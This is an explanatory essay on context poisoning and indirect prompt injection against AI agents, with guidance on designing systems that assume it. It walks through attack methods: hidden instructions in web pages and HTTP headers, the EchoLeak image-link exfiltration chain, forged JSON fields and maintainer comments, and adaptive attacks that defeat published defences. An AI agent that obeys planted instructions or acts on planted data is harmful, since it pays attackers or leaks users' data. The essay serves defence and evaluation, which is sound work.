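# Poisoned context in AI agents, and how to design systems that assume it

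## Why poisoned text can steer an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can cause actions such as sending a message, changing a file or moving money. To be of much use, an agent has to read text that neither its user nor its operator (the organisation that runs it) wrote. Context poisoning means placing text or false data where an agent will read it, in order to change what the agent does. When the planted text contains instructions and reaches the agent through content it processes rather than from its user, the attack is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need a password or a bug in the agent's code, only the ability to write somewhere the agent will read.

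### The agent loop

A language model by itself turns text into more text. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, assembles its input and carries out its tool calls. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and says that every agent has the same loop at its core. The harness collects the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and, in agents that keep them, stored notes. It turns all of this into one sequence of tokens, integers that each stand for a fragment of text. The model then generates more tokens, which form either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as opening a file. The harness executes any requested call, appends the result to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The loop stops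 when the model produces a message for the user instead of another call, which can happen after hundreds of calls.

The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output, and for most of a session it only grows. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, until the conversation gets too long and the harness replaces it with a condensed version. A sentence from the third tool result is therefore normally still in the context at the thirtieth call, and can still affect the model's output.

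### One sentence in an invoice

An AI office assistant at a small company might read mail and web pages, look up customer records, send mail, issue refunds and pay invoices. Some of these are consequential actions, meaning tool calls that change something outside the model or send data out. Payments, refunds and outgoing mail are all consequential. Fetching a web page can be too, because the URL can carry data to whoever runs the site.

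An employee asks the assistant to pay the invoice that the printing firm sent this morning. The model requests the email, and the harness fetches it and appends it to the context. The email gives an amount, a due date and a sentence saying that the firm has changed banks, with the new account number. The model proposes a payment with the right supplier, the right amount and the new account, and the harness carries it out. The assistant has done its job well if the printing firm wrote that sentence, but if a thief wrote it from a hijacked mailbox, the company has paid the thief. The words in the context are the same in both cases, so the agent cannot tell from the text alone whether an adversary wrote it, as *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes in its description of the threat.

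The case resembles a standard test in *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated environment for attacks on agents and defences against them. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. One of the attack goals is to make the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

The printing firm's sentence is context poisoning, but it supplies false data rather than an injected instruction. A different sentence in the same email might tell the assistant to issue a refund or mail out the customer list, which would be indirect prompt injection. Ma and colleagues include both outcomes in the attacker's aims: a legitimate tool call with arguments the attacker chose, and a tool call the user never asked for. They also sort user requests by how much the user leaves open. A user who asks the assistant to pay an invoice names the action and lets the email supply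 the details, while one who asks it to deal with whatever came in overnight leaves even the action to the email. Attacks succeeded far more often against the second kind of request. People delegate to agents largely to avoid spelling out the details, so this more vulnerable kind of request is also the more common one.

### Commands and data in one channel

Programmers met a version of this fault long before language models. When the office assistant looks up a customer, the tool sends a query to a database in SQL, a language for database commands. A careless programmer builds the query by gluing strings together:

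`"select * from customers where name = '" + name + "'"`

With an ordinary name this works. But if the name contains a quotation mark followed by another command, the quotation mark closes the string early and the database runs the remainder. This is SQL injection. The cure is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the statement and the name separately:

`"select * from customers where name = ?"`

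The database fixes the statement's structure while a question mark is still in place of the name, so it can only search for the name, whatever the name contains.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) group SQL injection with buffer overflows and cross-site scripting. In a buffer overflow, an attacker's data spills into memory that controls the program. In cross-site scripting, text from one visitor runs as code in another's browser. The researchers argue that engineers brought these attacks under control through structural changes rather than by getting better at recognising hostile input. They list the remedy for prompt injection as "open".

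The comparison with SQL injection dates from when the name "prompt injection" became popular. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software engineer Simon Willison (2022) described an example by Riley Goodside in which an application asks the model to translate some text, the text tells the model to ignore that request and output something else, and the model complies. The application had joined its own instructions to a stranger's text, as careless code does when it builds a SQL query. Willison wanted an interface with separate slots for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had both, and that injections in the data slot still worked. Within days, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable solution for prompt injection. In April 2023 he added to the original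 post that separating instructions from data through "parameterized prompts" looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

In these early cases the attacker was usually the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, in which a third party, not the user, plants the text. They demonstrated it on Bing Chat, through a web page open in the user's browser, and on mock applications they built. In one mock application, a mail assistant with access to an address book received a poisoned message and forwarded it to the user's contacts. They compared processing untrusted text to running arbitrary code.

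The cure for SQL injection does not carry over to language models because English has no grammar that separates commands from data. An SQL parser can determine whether each character belongs to a command or a value. But "Our account has changed, please use the new one" can inform one reader and direct another, and nothing in the sentence determines which it does. Developers have also trained models to follow instructions, which may appear anywhere in the input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. He concludes that there may never be a full cure like the one for SQL injection.

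Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not save the printing firm's customer, because the false account number would still get through as data. Similarly, a parameterised query stops a name from acting as a command but does not check that the name is the right one.

### What the model makes of labels

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned the missing separation into something measurable. Their example is a model whose task is to judge the sentiment of a business text. Into the text they slip a request to say what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has carried out the request instead of analysing it. More generally, let *s* be an instruction, *d* some data and *x* a short probe, and let *g*(*s*, *d*) be the model's distribution of outputs. The separation score is

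$$\mathrm{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}\;\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far apart two distributions lie and the average runs over many triples of *s*, *d* and *x*. It asks how much the model's behaviour changes when the probe moves from the data into the instructions. A model that simply glued its two inputs together would score exactly zero. In practice Zverev and colleagues count the cases where the telltale word appears with the probe among the instructions, and take the share of them in which it stays away when the probe sits in the data.

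In a 2024 test, none of the models separated instructions from data well. Those models are old now, but one example shows the problem clearly and involves no attacker. A simulated email client was told to summarise emails and never act on requests inside them. When a friendly message about a team event asked the recipient to send a confirmation, the client sent one.

The usual remedy is to label the text. Harnesses wrap each part of the context in markers for its role, such as system, user or tool output, and developers train models to give the roles different authority. The model should treat text marked as tool output as information and never follow instructions in it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters and role labels as good engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary. One reason is that the markers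 are part of the same stream of tokens as the text they label.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined models' internal activations to see what role markers do. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the role from the activations. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening in the open model gpt-oss-20b. The probe gave the model's reasoning passages an 85 percent probability of being reasoning. That probability was 83 percent with all the markers removed and 85 percent with the entire conversation marked as user text, in which case the user role got 2 percent. The style of the writing had outweighed the markers. It also did so when text written the way users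 write carried the tool marker, which is roughly the situation of an instruction hidden in an email. In four models, the probes gave the tool role less than 20 percent for such text.

A probe shows what information can be read from a model's activations, but that information may not be what drives the model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues also reworded forged reasoning to remove the model's characteristic style while keeping the argument, and the attack's success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. This is decent evidence that style influences the model's behaviour, at least for forged reasoning.

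*ASIDE* (2025) tries to build a boundary between instructions and data into the model's architecture. Data tokens enter the model in a rotated form, numerically distinct from instruction tokens, and the paper reports better separation even without dedicated safety training. The lack of a cure is therefore a limitation of present designs and has not been shown to apply to every possible design. But the rotation only makes it easier for the model to tell data from instructions. It doesn't force the model to treat them differently, so the protection is much weaker than what a parameterised query guarantees.

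### The confused deputy

The damage in the invoice case depends on a second old problem, which concerns authority. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler had permission to write files in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

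The compiler had permission to write to that file for another purpose, and it used that permission on behalf of a user who had none. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. He also considered the obvious patches, but checking for the billing file's name would miss the next sensitive file, and banning the whole directory would block legitimate uses. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would write there using only the user's authority.

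The office assistant is a deputy in this sense. It holds the company's authority to make payments so that it can serve employees. The sender of an incoming email has no such authority, but if a sentence from the email influences a payment, that payment still goes out on the company's authority, and the bank sees nothing odd. David C recommends viewing prompt injection this way, but he thinks one difference is decisive. A programmer can fix Hardy's compiler by stating in code which authority goes with which write, whereas a language model, he argues, is "inherently confusable" because nobody can state in code which sentences will influence its next output.

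### Jailbreaks, training data and "prompt poisoning"

A jailbreak is usually an attempt by the user to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden. In context poisoning, the user is usually the victim, and the action may be one that the assistant performs every day. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against a request to pay an invoice, which is wrong only because of where it came from. Zverev and colleagues make this point when they distinguish their problem from jailbreaking. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since some jailbreaks also work by imitating a more privileged role. Terminology varies too. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt injection" for attacks by both users and third parties.

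Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the examples from which a model learns. The fault is then in the model's parameters wherever anyone runs it. Context poisoning doesn't change the parameters, and it lasts as long as the text stays in the context or in a store from which the harness reloads it. It is also much easier to carry out. Greshake and colleagues liken indirect injection to backdoor attacks on models, but note that injection takes less skill and almost no control over the model. "Prompt poisoning" has no settled definition, and Greshake and colleagues use "poisoned prompts" without defining it. Anyone who finds the phrase in a vendor's document or a contract should ask which of these attacks the writer means.

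### The design assumption

Untrusted content is anything that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered. For the office assistant, that covers every incoming email, every web page, and the parts of customer records that customers fill in. The user's own message normally counts as trusted, though it may include a stranger's text that the user pasted in without reading closely.

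Designers therefore have to assume that any action the model proposes after reading untrusted content may be the attacker's choice. For risk assessment, David C writes, this means the possible harm equals the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Under a rule of thumb he cites from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model processing a party's information should drop to that party's privileges. A stranger who emails the company cannot order a refund, so a model that has just read that email should not be able to order one either.

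A system should not depend on its model never falling for poisoned text, even if models usually resist it. This holds even for a model that is very hard to fool, because an attacker can try many times and a payment may be impossible to reverse. The more serious objection is that designing for this makes agents less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues hold that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. Applied literally, this rule would stop the office assistant from paying any invoice on the basis of an email, which is a large part of what the company wants it for. They openly accept this kind of limit. Their designs give up the ability to perform arbitrary tasks, because they think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

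The company has some options between paying whatever the email asks and paying nothing, because ordinary software can check the model's tool calls. Unlike the text going into the model, a tool call has a fixed format, with a name and a set of fields. Software can compare the account number in a proposed payment with the one the company already has on file for the printing firm, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the email was.

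## List every way outside text reaches the agent

The company can compare an account number with its own file only if somebody realised beforehand that the number might come from a stranger. The design or review of an agent therefore starts with an inventory of its inputs. The harness is the place to look, because text enters the context only when the harness puts it there. A reviewer goes through the harness's code, finds each place where it adds text, and answers four questions about that text:

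1. Who can write it? What counts is the least trusted person who could, not the usual author.
2. Does a person see it before the agent acts on it?
3. Does it persist? An email stays in the mailbox until someone deletes it, and the agent may retrieve it months later for an unrelated request.
4. Which actions can follow? The answer includes every tool the agent can call while the text is in its context, and anything the user's screen does automatically with the model's output.

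Each field needs its own answers, since one tool result often contains text from several authors. A customer lookup may return a customer number that the company's software assigned and a delivery note that the customer typed.

The answer to the first question can also go out of date. Many software vendors publish a file called llms.txt, a short guide that tells AI agents how to install and use a product. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that researchers at Pandex checked 8,565 of these files and found 237 references to software packages that were missing, misspelled, out of date or hosted elsewhere. Anyone could claim some of the package names and web domains. The researchers put up their own code, which reported back when it ran, and the first agent ran it four minutes later. The task was only to build a small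 project from the vendor's documentation. Two GPT-5 models, Luna and Sol, ran the code at least 90 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 on medium effort ran it 30 percent of the time. The vendors had written their files in good faith and nobody had injected an instruction, but strangers could now control some of the packages and domains that the files pointed to.

### From web pages to pasted text

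A site's operator usually writes its pages, but other people write the comments, reviews and job advertisements on them. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for instructions aimed at AI systems. Of the instructions they confirmed, site operators had placed 80.6 percent, outside contributors such as job advertisers 17.6 percent, and commenters 1.8 percent. Limiting an agent to reputable sites does not exclude the last two groups, because they can write on those sites too.

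Anyone who knows an employee's address can reach the agent by email, even if the employee never opens the message. Colleagues with editing rights can change a shared file after someone has checked it, and on many storage services an outsider can share a new file into the user's folder.

Tool results can contain outside text even when they come from the company's own systems, because those systems store what outsiders typed into them. Outside text in code repositories mostly reaches programming agents. On a public project, a stranger can comment on a bug report or propose a change, and the agent that reads it can often run commands on the developer's computer.

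A message from another agent may contain text from anything that agent has read. If a supplier's ordering agent has read a poisoned web page, its message to the office assistant may carry the attacker's text even if it looks normal. The inventory should also include an agent's stored notes, its document collections and the descriptions of its installed tools.

Pasted text is easy to miss because the harness marks it as the user's own words, even when an employee copied it from a supplier's terms.

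An attacker can sometimes forge the user's command. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web, describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, that Manifold Security published in July 2026. The extension runs one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check whether a person had made the click. Any other extension in the same browser could forge a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar, without a poisoned page or email. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, rising to critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, because Claude then read the data silently. The inventory therefore needs a row for whatever can start a task, and "who can write it" has to include other software on the same machine.

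### Text that only the model receives

A person and a model can open the same page and receive different text. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, describes a test with a fake council page about bin collections. He planted six instructions in it:

- in an HTML comment, which browsers do not display
- in a block whose styling tells the browser not to show it
- in white text on a white background
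- in the alternative text of an image
- in an element one pixel in size
- in a visible note addressed to AI assistants

Four of the six reached the model as ordinary page text. The programs that extract a page's text from its source ignore styling, so they keep white text on a white background. They dropped the comment and the image description because they do not treat either as text. A person who opened the page saw a subscription price of £52, while the model received that price and an instruction to say the subscription was free.

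This test covered only the extraction tools one person tried, and other harnesses will give other results. A harness that gives the model the raw source will include the comments. Some browser agents remove invisible content before the model gets the page. A reviewer can check a particular harness by putting a harmless marker phrase in each hiding place and searching for it in a log of what the model received.

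Hidden text can also reach an agent through headers, the technical fields that a web server sends before the page itself. Headers describe things like the content type, and a site can add its own. ilsoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* explains that a browser ignores a header addressed to an AI, while an agent's fetching tool may pass the whole response to the model. One research site used such a header to suggest that agents download and run a program as part of a supposed security check. The program was a legitimate scanner, but an attacker could use the same method to suggest a harmful one.

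Hidden text can also carry data out. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail and files. A phishing email caused Copilot to search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, in invisible characters. The user had to click the link before any data left. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

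### EchoLeak

Half a year later, researchers at Aim Security found an attack on Copilot that needed no click. They named it EchoLeak, and its number in the public register of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct it from Aim's disclosure. The data moved as follows:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email. Its wording resembles a normal business request to the recipient, so Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts does not flag it. One line asks that the answer not mention the email.
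2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot's search retrieves the email and puts it in the context together with internal material.
3. The model writes an answer containing an image, and the image's web address includes sensitive details from the context. Microsoft's filter removes external links in the usual notation, but this link uses an alternative notation that the filter does not recognise.
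4. The employee's screen displays the answer and automatically tries to load the image. To load an image, a browser sends a request to its address, and here the address contains the secret.
5. The browser may load images only from approved domains, and the attacker's server is not among them. But a preview service belonging to Microsoft Teams is approved, and it fetches any address it receives. The request goes to Teams, which passes it on to the attacker.

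Copilot could not send email on its own, but data could still leave through the screen that displayed its answer. A designer who had listed only Copilot's tools would have missed this route, so the fourth question covers more than tool calls.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before Aim published it in June, and said it knew of no attacks on customers that had used it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when the user had connected it to Gmail. OpenAI's servers sent the request with the stolen data, so the victim's browser and the company's monitoring software might have shown nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and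 no campaign against real victims came to light.

### False data with no instruction

The planted text in EchoLeak was a request. The false account number in the printing firm's email was data, placed where a reader expects the sender's own claims. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a different case, in which the model mistakes planted data for something the system itself produced, such as the sender's address on an email.

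They divide the data in the context into a trusted part $D_T$, which the tool fills in, and an untrusted part $D_U$, such as the body of an email. The attacker adds some text $D_A$ to the untrusted part. With $I$ for the instructions and $\|$ for joining texts, an injected instruction works when the model's output is about the same as if the attacker's text stood among the instructions:

$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(I,(D_T,\;D_U\|D_A)\big)\approx \mathrm{LLM}\big(I\|D_A,\;(D_T,D_U)\big)$$

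Agent data injection works when the output is about the same as if that text stood in the trusted data:

$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(I,(D_T,\;D_U\|D_A)\big)\approx \mathrm{LLM}\big(I,(D_T\|D_A,\;D_U)\big)$$

The method resembles SQL injection. Tools usually return results in a format such as JSON, where quotation marks and braces show where each field begins and ends. The attacker writes an email whose body imitates the end of one message and the start of another, apparently from a colleague. The mail tool marks the planted quotation marks as plain characters, so ordinary software would still treat the text as one body. The model often reads it as two emails, so marking the characters doesn't reliably stop the attack as it would with ordinary software. The imitation doesn't have to be exact, since the attack on GPT-5.2 succeeded 41.8 percent of the time with the marked quotation marks and 38.8 percent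 of the time when dollar signs replaced them.

Choi and colleagues made this work on products in use. In a shop's product reviews, they planted text that looked like a "Read More" button but had the internal number of the "Buy Now" button. A browser agent asked to summarise the reviews clicked it and bought the product. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, they posted a comment with a second, fake comment inside it that appeared to come from one of the project's maintainers. Three programming agents ran the command in the fake comment. The agents asked the user for approval first, but their explanation repeated the misreading and presented the command as a maintainer's fix, so the user would probably agree. In a third attack, the description of a proposed code change contained a forged record of the agent having already inspected the code. The agent approved the change based on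 the harmless code in the forged record, then merged the malicious code.

They then tested six models from the second half of 2025 on questions about tool results, such as who wrote the first comment. The attack succeeded in 31 to 43 percent of cases with JSON data and in 33 to 100 percent with web pages. Newer models may do better or worse. The attacker has to know how the harness formats data, but anyone who can run the agent on their own computer can usually find out.

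To test agents, the researchers added 108 such attacks to the AgentDojo tests and ran them on GPT-5.2. Without extra defences, 49.1 percent succeeded, compared with 0.2 percent of 935 ordinary instruction injections. A model that is very good at ignoring planted instructions can evidently still be vulnerable to planted data.

Detectors of injected instructions do not help much against planted data. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that screens incoming text, flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections. It looks for phrases that try to redirect the model, but the planted data contains only names, numbers and records like the genuine ones around it. A second defence used another model to judge whether the agent's actions matched the user's request. It let 94 of the 108 through, because paying the wrong account still matches a request to pay the invoice.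 It referred the other 14 to a person but gave the right reason for only one.

Only the strictest version of CaMeL, a defence that tracks where each value came from, stopped every attack in the test, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5 to 36.5 percent. Adding an unguessable random suffix to the field names reduced task completion far less and cut the attack success rate to 28.7 percent. This defence failed when an attacker added an extra item to a list, such as a fake transaction, and the agent included it in the total.

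A field can be trustworthy in the mail tool's output but not after a model has read it. If a check depends on who sent an email, the harness should take the address directly from the mail tool rather than ask the model.

### What people have found on the open web

Planted instructions are rare on the public web, and most are crude. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 in Common Crawl, on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one in 87,000. Two further sources brought the total to about 15,400. More than half of these were meant to make the model output garbage, about 4,100 were requests not to reuse personal or copyrighted content, and only 13 were attempts to obtain secrets. Just 54 templates covered 95 percent of cases. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance peaked at 8 percent, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to about 1 percent or less when the page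 kept its structure.

Google also searched Common Crawl, which adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Google's researchers looked for typical phrases, had the Gemini model judge the intent behind each match, and checked the results by hand. They found mainly pranks, attempts to promote a business, and messages to keep AI agents away. A few pages aimed to steal data or delete files, but with little skill. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the increase may represent a small number of pages.

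Later reports describe attempts to get money through agents. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* summarises findings by the security company Forcepoint, including a page with a complete PayPal transaction for agents that can make payments. In July 2026, Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that another company, Zscaler, had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, wrote that criminals were developing tools for the purpose. In the newest large scan, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) found 7,959 sites that send headers aimed at AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts among them. Her company, Signals Corps, also read the llms.txt files of 113,457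 sites and found two attempts. Forcepoint, Zscaler and Signals Corps all sell security products, which is a reason for some caution about alarming findings, but hardly about low counts.

All the large scans share two limits. They search for known phrases or openly AI-directed text, so they would miss a message like the EchoLeak email, which was worded as normal business. They also cover only public pages. Common Crawl contains no private inboxes and, as Google notes, leaves out most social media. The low numbers are weak evidence of safety for an assistant that pays invoices from email.

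### The inventory for the office assistant

Until someone limits the assistant's powers, all its tools are always available, so any input can lead to any action. The last column of the table therefore lists the actions that each input affects most directly. "Data out" includes sending mail, fetching a web address, and displaying an image in an answer. The table omits code repositories because this assistant doesn't read any.

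| Input | Who can write it | Does a person see it first? | How long it persists | Actions it feeds most directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request typed by an employee | The employee, or software that can imitate the employee's clicks and typing | Yes, unless software forged it | One session | All |
| Text pasted by an employee | Whoever wrote the original | Partly, since hidden text can come along | One session | Whatever the employee asked for |
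| Email subject and body | Anyone who knows the address | Often not | Until someone deletes it | Payments, refunds, data out |
| Sender and date of an email | The mail service, though text in a body can imitate them | Only if the employee opens the email | As long as the email | Payments |
| Attachments and linked files | The sender, and anyone with editing rights | Rarely in full | Until someone deletes them, and linked files can change | Payments, data out |
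| Web pages, including comments and headers | The site's operator, people who post there, and any later owner of the domain | Usually not | As long as the site keeps them, with changes at any time | Data out |
| Customer records, fields filled in by staff | Employees | Yes, when they enter them | Years | Refunds |
| Customer records, fields filled in by customers | Any customer | Rarely | Years | Refunds, data out |
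| Results from the payment and refund tools | The payment software, and payers who write the payment reference | Rarely | Years | Further payments and refunds |
| Messages from other companies' agents | Anyone whose text those agents have read | Rarely | Until someone deletes them | Payments, data out |
| The assistant's stored notes | Anyone whose text was in the context when the assistant wrote them | Rarely | Across sessions | All |

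## Measure how often the model itself is fooled

Each row of the inventory is a place where the model may read an attacker's text. The company also needs to know how often the model will act on that text, because the rest of the system has to stop any attack that gets past the model. Developers have tried to lower this rate by changing the model or what it reads.

### Ranking, marking and training

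Developers train models to give role markers different levels of authority, which they call the instruction hierarchy. The operator's system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks anything in a tool result. The ranking fails when writing style influences the model more than the markers do, as it did in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Narisetty and colleagues collected figures for GPT-4o-mini, an older model with this training. Existing attacks on it scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 would mean they always worked.

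Other defences change the text the model reads and leave the model unchanged. Spotlighting puts special delimiters around tool results and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside them. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result, so that the request is the last thing the model reads. Both are easy to add, and Microsoft uses spotlighting in its products, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with five fixed attacks. The average attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal) was 33 percent without a defence, 29 percent with spotlighting and 17 percent with sandwiching. Spotlighting made almost no difference against an attack that imitated the harness's role markers.

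A third approach is to train the model on examples of injections. In StruQ, the developer records what the model does on a task with clean data, plants an injection in the data, and trains the model to take the same actions anyway. In He and colleagues' notation, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid H'_t)\Big],$$

where $a_t$ is the action from the clean run at step $t$, $H'_t$ is the context at that step with the injection in it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the action. SecAlign works with pairs of responses to the same poisoned input. It makes the response that does the user's task more probable, relative to the response that obeys the injection.

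This kind of training can make a model less useful. Legitimate emails contain many imperatives, and a model may learn to stop whenever it encounters one. When He and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B StruQ-style training on one set of attacks, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40 to 15 percent.

### Detectors and activation probes

A detector is a separate classifier that reads each tool result before the agent does. Most are small language models trained on known injections and harmless text. When a detector flags an email, the harness usually discards the whole email, including the parts the user needs. In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, a detector called PromptGuard blocked two of the five attacks completely. But the agent then finished fewer than 20 percent of the users' tasks, compared with 46 percent under the same attacks without the detector. An attacker can therefore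 stop such an agent from working even when the detector prevents theft.

Two other detectors rely on a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the model does not repeat the word, it is probably following instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, instructions in the tool results probably caused it, since the second run did not include the user's request.

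Researchers can also look for signs of an injection in a model's activations. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, using activations from eight open models taken just before each model began its reply. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen poisoned turn above a randomly chosen clean one, where guessing gives 0.5. The best probes scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on attacks, system prompts and types of task that were all absent from training.

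The models often obeyed the injections anyway. Dong and colleagues had another model rewrite injections until they worked on the agent, and the probe still recognised these almost perfectly. The activations evidently contained information about the attack while the model carried it out. When the probe's score is high, their defence inserts a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning. On difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2 to 2.9 percent on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6 percent to zero on Qwen3.5-27B.

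These results are promising, but the search kept injections that fooled the agent regardless of their probe score. An attacker who knew about the probe would also select for a low score. In the hardest test set for one of the models, about a quarter of the turns contained an injection, far more than in a real inbox. If one email in 10,000 is poisoned and a probe wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones, the company gets about a hundred false alarms for each real attack.

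### How to read an AgentDojo score

Many of these figures come from *AgentDojo*, so it helps to know what it counts. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has its own user tasks, 97 in total, and its own attacker goals. The security cases pair every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment:

$$40\times 6+21\times 5+20\times 7+16\times 9=629$$

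*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the collection had grown to more than 900 pairs. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated environment to see, for instance, whether money has left the account. The designers did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

An agent gets three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks it completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

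A low attack success rate can mean that the agent is robust, or only that it isn't capable enough to do what the attacker asked. In the original 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. One attacker goal required the agent to book an expensive hotel and mail out the user's personal details. It never succeeded against GPT-4o, which often did only one of the two. The attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the benign utility.

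The score also depends on how the attack is written. Addressing GPT-4o by the name of a different model cut one attack's success rate from 45.8 to 23.7 percent. Trying four wordings and counting the most successful one for each case raised the success rate by about ten percentage points. The standard attacks are all instructions, so a good score is weak evidence that the model resists planted data. Choi and colleagues had to add planted data to the test.

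### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

A fixed list of attacks was written before the defence existed, whereas a real attacker can study the defence first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attacks that adapt. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The automated methods repeatedly propose an attack, try it on the defended model, score the result and use the score to improve the next proposal. One trains a language model to write better attacks, and another has a language model mutate the best ones so far. The study also included a competition with more than 500 human participants.

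| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret word | Bypassed in every case |
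| MELON | Second run with a dummy request | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |
| RPO | Optimised prompt, against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training, against jailbreaks | 100% |

Spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as few as 1 percent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and Meta-SecAlign 2 percent. Many of the successful injections disguised the attacker's task as a routine step that had to come before the user's request. A detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of legitimate business email.

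The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers followed each defence's original test set-up and those differ. They also gave the attacker effectively unlimited computing power, and they let the attack on the detectors see the detector's confidence score, which a stranger emailing the office assistant cannot see. But the human participants had only limited information and feedback, and they still broke every defence they faced. In one subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the humans together succeeded in every scenario.

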